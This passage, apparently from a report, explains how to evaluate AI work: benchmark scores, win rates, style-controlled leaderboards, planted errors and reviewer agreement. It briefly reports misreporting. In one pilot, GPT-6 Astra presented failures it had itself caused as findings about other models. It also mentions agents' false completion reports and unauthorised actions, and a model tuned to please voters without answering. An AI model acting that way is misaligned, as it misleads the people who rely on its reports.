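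The rise from 47.6% to around 85% can be read as a measure of progress only if the same kind of expert judged the work in both cases. The testing company Artificial Analysis, for example, runs a variant called GDPval-AA that replaces the experts with an AI grader. This makes it affordable to test every new model, but the grader's verdicts are not those of people in the occupation.

Models do much worse on some other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a paying client would accept it as at least as good. When the index came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 reached 15.8% and Opus 4.8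 reached 8.3%. Opus 4.8 had scored 84.5% on the public GDPval tasks and 58.9% on Mercor's version. A statement that a model "matches professionals" on some percentage of tasks is of little use without a description of the tasks and the professionals.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could produce work that it would accept from its own staff. It gave them 11 tasks from its daily business, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Evaluators applied the criteria they would use for an employee, but this was not a blind comparison.

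*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed.

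Newer models did not change the overall conclusion. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that then led Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard for an employee.

The high GDPval scores and Epoch's verdict are compatible. A deliverable can be better than a particular professional's and still need corrections, and Epoch's tasks required models to gather context that GDPval includes in its requests. Epoch's verdict also reflects one organisation's exacting standards on 11 tasks. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates chart-making in its own work.

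### Reviews of 124 manuscripts

AI won by a far wider margin in a study of scientific reviewing. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) deliberately chose a strong human baseline, using reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives researchers comments on a paper before they submit it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who are well paid, read the whole anonymous manuscript and write at least a page and a half to two pages. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

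The study covers 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, because ten manuscripts had two. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the first, it had the human reviewers' original guidelines and no tools. This is the fairer comparison, because the model and the human reviewers had nearly the same instructions. In the second, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did 12.4 times per review on average. This is closer to how a journal would actually use the model.

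GPT-5.5, a model from another company, judged the pairs. It compared the reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, sources and figures, leaving out any area that did not apply to the paper. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area.

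For the overall ranking, however, GPT-5.5 received only the two reviews, not the manuscript, so it could reward a review for seeming well informed. Suppose one review objects that a survey had only 40 participants when it actually had 400. The objection looks specific and serious, and GPT-5.5 could not check it without the manuscript.

King and Worthington later repeated the comparison with the full manuscript. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI review was still preferred in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and that GPT-5.5 never preferred the human review in both orders. The missing manuscript therefore does not explain the result. A judge that has the manuscript can still overlook a false claim in a persuasive review, so checking the claims separately is more informative.

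King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims, and no invented sources. A lower rate does not necessarily mean fewer errors in each review. If a human review contained 20 claims and 6% were wrong, while an AI review contained 60 and 2% were wrong, each would have an average of 1.2 wrong claims, but the AI review would have 58.8 correct claims and the human review 18.8.

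Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers, by contrast, were correct less often than the top-rated human. The conflict could be due to that study's older models, its human judges, or its papers, which came mostly from the natural sciences. King and Worthington also mention two other studies from 2026 with opposing results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were written by AI, and they rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

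An AI judge may also simply prefer AI prose. To address this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also had three former editors of leading journals each judge ten pairs of reviews without knowing which were the AI's. The editors chose the AI review 26 times out of 30, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the AI judge alone. Still, 30 judgments from three people are weaker evidence than one each from 30 people, because an editor who likes long, orderly reports may favour them every time.

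On this evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better comments on these drafts than well-paid specialists did. King and Worthington did not measure whether following the comments led to better papers, or test whether an editor could rely on an AI review to accept or reject a paper.

### What a win rate leaves out

Like an accuracy score, a win rate doesn't measure how much harm an error does. Suppose the contract company's reviewers prefer the model's memo in 120 of 200 pairs and the lawyer's in the other 80. The model's win rate is 60%, but its memos miss four termination deadlines, while the lawyers' memos miss one. Each missed deadline costs the company $20,000 on average, and an hour of a lawyer's time costs $100.

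| | Model | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 60% | 40% |
| Missed deadlines in 200 memos | 4 | 1 |
| Missed deadlines in 4,000 memos, at the same rate | 80 | 20 |
| Annual cost of missed deadlines | $1,600,000 | $400,000 |
| Annual cost of lawyers' time (3,000 hours) | $0 | $300,000 |
| Total | $1,600,000 | $700,000 |

The company would save $300,000 on lawyers but lose an additional $1.2 million through missed deadlines. To cost no more than the lawyers, the model could miss at most 35 deadlines a year, fewer than one per 100 memos. The test included so few missed deadlines that the true rates could differ a good deal from these, but the company would not have discovered the problem at all from the win rate.

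This could happen even if the reviewers made no mistakes. They could have spotted all four missed deadlines and preferred the lawyer's memo each time. The model would still have won 120 of the other 196 pairs because its memos were clearer.

A win rate can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model loses 70% of comparisons because lawyers' memos are slightly more elegant, but it never misses a deadline, it may be the better choice. In GDPval, expert raters found about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables acceptable.

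Winning doesn't show that the work is correct, either. Suppose that both the lawyer and the model overlook the amendment in the lift-maintenance contract. The reviewer has to choose between two wrong memos and prefers the one that is easier to read. If the model wrote that memo, it wins despite a critical error. The company can catch this only by checking both memos against the reference answer, which it should do before the reviewers compare them.

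Someone also has to find out whether the model has done well on a particular task, and that takes time. In GDPval, the average task took a professional 404 minutes, and experts needed 109 minutes to assess a model's deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries GPT-5 once, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if it is not good enough. GPT-5 itself needed about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the professional has to redo 61% of the tasks, so the expected time is:

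4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is about 12% faster than working without AI, although GPT-5 produced its deliverable 90 times as fast as a person. On these figures, trying a model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down.

The calculation counts work as usable only if it wins, so it makes GPT-5 look slower than it is when a losing deliverable was good enough or needed only a small repair. It also assumes that the professional recognises every bad deliverable, which the contract company can't assume of its managers. As the researchers point out, it doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes.

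## Removing the effect of style from comparisons

A clear but wrong memo can win a comparison, so a win rate partly measures style. An evaluator with thousands of comparisons can estimate how much length and formatting influenced reviewers' choices and subtract that effect. Most experience with this method comes from public chatbot rankings.

### From votes to a ranking

The best-known ranking began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators later called it LMArena and now call it Arena. A visitor types a request and receives answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes.

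The operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a number for its strength, and a computer chooses the numbers that best fit all the votes. The difference between two strengths is the log-odds of a win, meaning the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

If A wins 60% of its votes against B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are 0.405. An even match has log-odds of 0. The method adds log-odds to compare models that voters haven't compared directly. If B wins 70% of its votes against C (log-odds 0.847), A's log-odds against C should be about 1.25, so A should win about 78% of the votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the assumption behind this step on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for similar models.

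Published scores are usually the strengths rescaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On this scale, A's 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

### Adding style to the calculation

To take out style, the evaluator adds a term to the equation:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + weight × difference in style

Suppose that A's answers are twice as long as B's, and that doubling the length adds 0.30 to the log-odds of winning a vote. Between two equally strong models, voters would then choose the longer answer 57% of the time. Subtracting 0.30 from A's log-odds of 0.405 leaves 0.105, so with answers of equal length A would win only about 53% of the votes, and its lead would shrink from 70 points to 18.

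The computer estimates the weight from the same votes as the strengths, which is possible only because answers vary in length. If A always wrote twice as much as B, and there were no other models, any split of the 0.405 between strength and length would fit the votes equally well. In practice A sometimes writes briefly, and the votes then show how it does without the extra length.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measured style by an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They divided each difference in length by the combined length of both answers. A difference of 20 tokens (the short pieces of text in which models write) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. When one answer is twice as long as the other, the difference always counts as one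 third, and multiplying that by a weight of 0.90 would produce the 0.30 in the example.

### How the rankings changed

*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, presented the site's first style-controlled ranking. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style measures.

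A few months earlier, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests with an AI grader. The grader compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and the average result is a win rate. Dubois and colleagues fitted an equation with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request, then set the length term to zero.

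To test the correction, they asked the same models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's usual answers.

| Model | Win rate | Concise answers | Usual answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
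| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Corrected | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Adding one sentence to the instructions could change GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. The correction reduced that range to about 10 points, and Mixtral's corrected score hardly changed. Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with detailed answers than with concise ones, either because the correction was incomplete or because the detailed answers were better.

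The correction also reordered the leaderboard. A Snorkel model based on one of Mistral's had a raw win rate of 34.9%, more than twice that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were also more than twice as long. After the correction for length, both models had win rates of about 30%.

Dubois and colleagues report that the corrected ranking matched Chatbot Arena's better, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. The improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.07), and a ranking can match the voters' preferences and still be wrong. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of a model's quality.

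Developers can also exploit a length correction. Dubois and colleagues took a weak set of answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The correction attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a safeguard that attributes poor results to the model first lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Even without cutting answers, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected score varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

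### Style control in 2026

Arena has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). It publishes its rankings for text, image understanding, search and documents both with and without style control, but publishes only one version of its rankings for code, images and video.

The operators adapt their corrections to how people vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 they made the uncorrected ranking the default for search, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 they added terms for two other biases they had found in votes cast during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

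Arena has partly moved away from votes when evaluating work done by agents. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, also counts user actions, such as downloading a file or correcting the agent. An index added in October tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, controls for waiting time as well as length and formatting when it ranks models. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With all the controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from fifth to third.

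### Criticisms of public voting

Surge AI, a company that runs a competing ranking, says visitors vote on answers they have not checked. It examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Coin tosses would have produced about as much disagreement if every vote had been a choice between two answers. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that three experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties, in a sample of 100 votes on answers that drew on web searches. That is close to the 71% agreement among GDPval's experts, though on very different work. The votes are therefore probably not random, but people can agree on an answer without having checked it.

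Developers can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena. According to Surge AI, when the model was asked what time it was, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but no answer. LMArena said that Meta should have disclosed that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, added the public version and changed its rules.

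A third dispute was about private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that large companies could test many versions in secret and publish only the best score. Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that Meta had tested 27. The critics' simulation suggested that publishing only the best score could add more than 100 points. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the critics had chosen the simulation's variance arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain disappears as new votes come in. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, while an 11-point lead means winning less than 52%.

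Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, still allows private testing of several versions, but marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. New votes remove the part of the score that was due to luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version voters like best. LMArena considers picking a version this way a legitimate way to find a good model. For a buyer who needs correct work, it works only to the extent that voters prefer correct answers.

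An outsider could also manipulate the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed in a simulation that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. Arena has filtered out users with abnormal voting patterns since September 2025.

Rankings of this kind favour answers that seem helpful. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) lists factual correctness among the things these rankings only weakly enforce, and controlling for style does not add a check on facts.

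### When length is part of the quality

A memo that explains how to give notice is longer and more useful than one that doesn't. If one model writes longer memos because it includes the duty to report faults, style control will remove some of the credit it should get for completeness. Structure can matter just as much, since a manager finds a deadline sooner when it has its own heading.

Votes alone cannot show whether people chose a longer answer for its length or for its content, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Explaining the reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French government-backed ranking, makes the same point about Li and colleagues' work, noting that the order changed but the analysis could not show whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

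Scale AI's control for waiting time may have removed some real quality. Voters preferred slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling only for waiting time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh. But Scale AI also found that such reasoning, which takes time, helped on difficult requests.

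In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes, and style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 points to 208. If the preference for longer answers were only bias, correcting for it would probably have brought the ranking closer to benchmark results, but the correlation was 0.73 without the correction and 0.72 with it. Models that wrote more still tended to rank higher after the correction. With only ten models, this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that style control brings a ranking closer to measured ability.

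### Changing the style by experiment

An evaluator who controls the test can change the style of the outputs instead of estimating its effect. The simplest way is to have somebody rewrite every output in one plain style before review. The contract company could turn the sentence about the lift agreement's renewal into "Last day for notice: 30 September 2027", and rewrite the lawyers' memos in the same way. This also makes it harder for reviewers to recognise which outputs the AI wrote.

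The rewriter, whether a person or a model, must not see the contract, or it may correct the date. Rewriting a memo as a plain list might also remove a warning, such as "The deadline appears to be 30 September, but check the amendment". A lawyer should therefore check every date, amount and expression of doubt in a sample of the rewritten memos against the originals. Even a perfect rewrite removes good organisation along with decoration, so the company would have to score the original presentation separately.

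A second kind of experiment measures how far style sways the reviewers. The company's lawyers prepare four memos on each of several contracts: polished and correct, polished and wrong, plain and correct, plain and wrong. The wrong ones all give a termination deadline a month too late. Each reviewer sees only one memo per contract and decides whether to approve it. These are invented approval rates:

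| | Correct deadline | Wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Polished memo | 90% | 60% |
| Plain memo | 80% | 20% |

Polish raises approval of correct memos by 10 points and of wrong ones by 40. The reviewers notice wrong deadlines much less often in polished memos, so the company can't rely on their approval of any polished memo. If polish had raised both rates by 10 points, the company could conclude that its reviewers were slightly lenient towards good writing.

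Ware and Williams followed the same logic in their six lectures, which varied delivery and content separately. Wu and Aji applied it to machine-written answers in *Style Over Substance* (2023). They produced deliberately flawed answers and had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare them. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then had the judges rate separate qualities, including accuracy, instead of giving one overall verdict. This improved the AI models' judgments, especially of facts, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments. Asking people to score accuracy separately helps little if they can't or don't check it.

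### Choosing a method

A company choosing a chatbot for casual conversation can use the raw win rate, because it mainly wants to know what users like. Statistical control suits large collections of votes on open-ended requests that have no reference answers. An evaluator who uses it should publish the rankings with and without the correction. If a model drops ten places after the correction, a buyer should read some of its long answers to see whether they contain more information or only more words.

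The contract company has only 200 pairs, too few to estimate a weight for length very precisely. But it knows roughly how long a useful memo is, so it can set a length limit in the instructions for both the model and the lawyers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* recommends the same approach for benchmarks, because the right length of an answer is often unclear unless the request specifies it. Rewriting is worth the extra work if reviewers can still recognise the model's prose, and the four-memo experiment is worth running if the company intends to rely on the reviewers' approval later. The company needs none of these methods to check the deadlines, because it can compare each memo with the lawyers' reference answers.

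## Checking the reviewers, and judging work in an unfamiliar field

The company has reference answers for only 200 contracts. To find out how often the model's memos on other contracts are wrong, it has to rely on reviewers who read each memo alongside the contract. The error rate they report depends on how many errors they notice. If 20 of 200 memos are wrong and a reviewer notices only 10 of those 20, the reviewer will report an error rate of 5% instead of 10%.

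Professionals often miss a large share of errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three scientific papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine, depending on the paper. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which 20 doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

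### Planting errors

The contract company can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the work, as Ma and colleagues did with their 20 professionals. All the company's figures in this section are invented.

The company takes 150 memos that match the lawyers' reference answers. A lawyer leaves 100 untouched and puts one error into each of the other 50: 20 wrong deadlines, 15 wrong payment terms and 15 missing obligations. The company mixes these with 200 ordinary memos whose quality it wants to measure. It gives all 350 to reviewers who have not seen the reference answers, and does not tell them which memos are which. Afterwards it removes the faulty memos so no manager acts on one.

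Suppose the reviewers flag 40 of the 50 faulty memos and five of the 100 untouched ones. Their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they flag, is 80%, and the 20% they miss are false acceptances. Their false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs they wrongly flag, is 5%. The company should also calculate the catch rate for each class of error, because the overall rate can hide a serious weakness. For example, the reviewers might have found 18 of the 20 wrong deadlines and 14 of the 15 wrong payment terms, but only eight of the 15 missing obligations.

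The untouched memos have to be correct, or a reviewer who spots a real mistake in one will appear to have raised a false alarm. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 clinical notes commonly used as reference answers. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with the recorded consultation.

Deleting a fact convincingly is also hard, because documents often state the same fact more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a clinical note, only 71 passed the researchers' checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. If a contract memo states the deadline in the first paragraph and again in a list of dates, the lawyer has to change both.

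Clumsy planted errors make reviewers look better than they are. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people read 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into scientific papers and judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too easy to show differences between the systems, and making harder errors required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. The company can avoid much of this problem by copying the model's real mistakes from the first test into other memos.

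The share of faulty memos can also affect how carefully reviewers check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more figures when it was told that errors were more common. Similarly, a person who finds an error in every third memo may read more carefully than on an ordinary day. The company planted errors in 50 of the 350 memos, or one in seven, which is still more than it would hope to see in normal work.

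### Agreement between reviewers

Planting errors takes effort, so evaluators often just check whether two reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers have each judged the same 200 ordinary memos.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| First reviewer accepts | 10 | 168 | 178 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

They agree on 12 + 168 = 180 memos, which is 90%. But both accept most memos, so they would often agree even if they flagged memos at random. Each flags 11%, so by chance both would flag 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.2% and both would accept 0.89 × 0.89 = 79.2%, for a total agreement of 80.4%.

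Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The 0.49 describes the reviewers' agreement better than the 90% does, because both reviewers flagged only 12 of the 32 memos that at least one of them flagged.

Low agreement can mean that the criteria are vague. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how serious omissions were, kappa was 0.18. With a written rubric it was 0.66, but that comparison used a different pair of models and different omissions, so the rubric may not account for the whole increase.

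High agreement does not prove that reviewers are right. If two reviewers both skip the amendments at the back of a contract, they will agree that a memo with the old deadline is sound. Reviewers can also agree because they have read the same thing. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four people who had read the same AI critique of a paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the later scores together without making them more accurate.

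### Twelve experts and 26 planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) measured both agreement and catch rates in a test of an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

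The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some errors were planted. They later discarded eight of the 34 altered scores as invalid, which shows that planted errors need checking too. In the table, a catch means that an expert rated their agreement with a planted score as 1 or 2 out of 5.

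| Planted error | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Score too high | 51% |
| Score too low | 40% |
| Wrong by two points | 29% |
| Wrong by three points | 41% |
| Wrong by four points | 55% |
| All 26 errors | 44% |

The false alarm rate was 10%. Given a random planted score and a random correct one, the experts would agree less with the planted score 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they could not tell them apart. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts use the system critically. That is fair, but the experts did not object to more than half of the planted errors, including almost half of the largest ones. A wrong date in a contract should be easier to catch than a wrong teaching score, because teaching quality is partly a matter of taste.

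The study also contains a real case of a shared blind spot. In a video about meiosis, a type of cell division, the narrator said that DNA is copied in a phase called prophase I, when it is copied earlier. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation in the first round, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Planted errors would have revealed this blind spot only if the person planting them had known enough biology to think of this mistake.

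### Correcting the error rate

Once the company knows its reviewers' catch rate and false alarm rate, it can estimate how many memos are really wrong. Reviewers flag some of the wrong memos and, by mistake, some of the sound ones:

flagged rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

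Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders. It works only if reviewers are more likely to flag wrong work than sound work.

The first reviewer flagged 22 of the 200 ordinary memos, or 11%. With a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the estimated share of wrong memos is (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 8%, or 16 memos. The reviewer would catch about 13 of those and wrongly flag about nine of the 184 sound ones, which adds up to the 22 flagged.

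Suppose the company is also considering paralegals as a cheaper alternative to its lawyers, and the reviewers flag 8% of the paralegals' memos. The estimates depend on whether the reviewers are as good at finding errors in the model's smooth prose as in the paralegals' writing.

| Memos | Flagged rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 8% | 80% | 5% | 4% |
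| Model, if errors are as easy to find | 11% | 80% | 5% | 8% |
| Model, if errors are harder to find | 11% | 60% | 5% | about 11% |

Judging by the flagged rates, the model is slightly worse than the paralegals. After the correction, it is estimated to make two to three times as many errors as they do. In the last row, the estimate is almost the same as the flagged rate only because missed errors and false alarms roughly cancel out.

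A company that planted errors only in the paralegals' memos would use the 80% catch rate for both sources and underestimate the model's error rate, so it has to plant errors in each source's own style. For the model, the lawyer should change the date and everything that depends on it while keeping the prose as smooth as before. The false alarm rate can also differ, for instance if reviewers distrust anything that looks AI-written. METR's comparison with human programmers adjusted for reviewers who reject good work, and planted errors supply the missing estimate of how often reviewers accept bad work.

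*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when an evaluator assumes that an AI grader has the same error rates for every model. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another on biology questions, but it appeared about 12 points worse in the uncorrected verdicts of two AI graders, which were much poorer at judging its answers. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models made it appear 33 points worse with one grader and 22 points worse with the other. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the result was then too imprecise to show which model was better.

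In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, such as invented films, and compared different follow-up questions. The grader's false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the question, but each figure came from a small sample. One apparent difference of 9.3 points between two follow-up questions shrank to 2.3 points when another model labelled the same answers.

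The corrected estimate is also uncertain because every rate used to calculate it is uncertain. With 50 planted errors and 100 untouched memos, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 16% for the company's estimate of 8%. Little of this uncertainty comes from the catch rate, so when errors are rare, the company reduces it more by adding sound memos than by planting more errors.

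With very little data, the formula can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two rates was based on only three cases, and three of four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula also can't make up for a very poor reviewer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that if a checker catches only about a fifth of the errors, a flagged rate near zero is almost no guide to the true rate.

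### Five options for an evaluator who lacks the expertise

An evaluator without legal training can run all these calculations but cannot establish which memos are sound, and asking more non-lawyers does not solve the problem. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate, and that two models' judgments may match each other but differ from an expert's. If the company's managers had to assess the memos without the legal department, they would have five options.

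| Option | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pay experts to check a random sample | 75 hours, or $7,500, for 100 memos | A small sample can miss rare errors |
| Use past cases with known outcomes | A few days of searching the files | There may be few cases, and many errors leave no trace |
| Demand sources, quotations and calculations | A few minutes per memo | Quotations can be accurate but incomplete |
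| Have the work done twice | A second set of memos, plus an expert for the disagreements | Both versions can contain the same error |
| Use AI critiques or debates | Often less than a dollar per memo, plus time to check the points raised | The AI can raise false alarms or argue well for a wrong answer |

Paying experts is the best choice if the managers need an error rate. They can draw 100 memos at random and pay an outside lawyer to compare each with its contract. At 45 minutes per memo and $100 an hour, this costs $7,500. To check the lawyer's work, the managers can have another lawyer plant errors in a few extra memos.

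Testing the model on past cases requires less expertise because the answer is already known. If the company missed a deadline two years ago and had to pay for another year, the managers know the correct date and can see whether the model finds it. But such cases are few and often unusual. A wrong deadline on a contract that nobody wanted to end causes no dispute, so nobody records it.

#### Sources and quotations

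Managers can ask the model to quote the clause that sets each deadline and to show how it calculated the date. Anyone can then search the contract for the quoted words and count 90 days back on a calendar. These checks take little effort and expose invented clauses and simple arithmetic errors.

A source can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described legal research tools that cite real cases for principles the cases do not contain. The lift-maintenance memo would also pass a check that its source exists, because the outdated deadline is in the main contract.

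Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that reading the output can never reveal what is missing, and that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. This is a strong objection to any check that starts from the memo. It is less of a problem for contracts than for legal research, because a contract is a finite document. A manager can at least ask for a list of all its amendments and annexes and check whether the memo mentions each one.

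Software can help check citations, but its false alarms create extra work. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and tests whether models can detect such errors in 1,300 excerpts. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55%. These figures imply that roughly six in ten of its flags were wrong.

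#### Doing the work twice

Comparing two independent versions shows a lay reader where to look for errors. If one memo gives 30 September and the other 31 August, at least one is wrong. The managers can see that the dates differ without understanding the contract, and a lawyer can settle the question.

The saving depends on how independent the errors are. Suppose two models each give a wrong deadline in 2% of the 4,000 contracts, which is 80 contracts each. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only one or two contracts. If they make half of their errors on the same contracts and give the same wrong date there, those 40 errors will pass unnoticed. The other 80 errors, 40 from each model, will show up as disagreements, and a lawyer can check those contracts in 60 hours.

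Running the same model again is a poor substitute for running a different one. When Litvak ran models three times on the papers with planted errors, the extra runs found nothing new. The best system found 71 errors, while all the systems combined found 93. The remaining seven were all omissions.

### AI critiques

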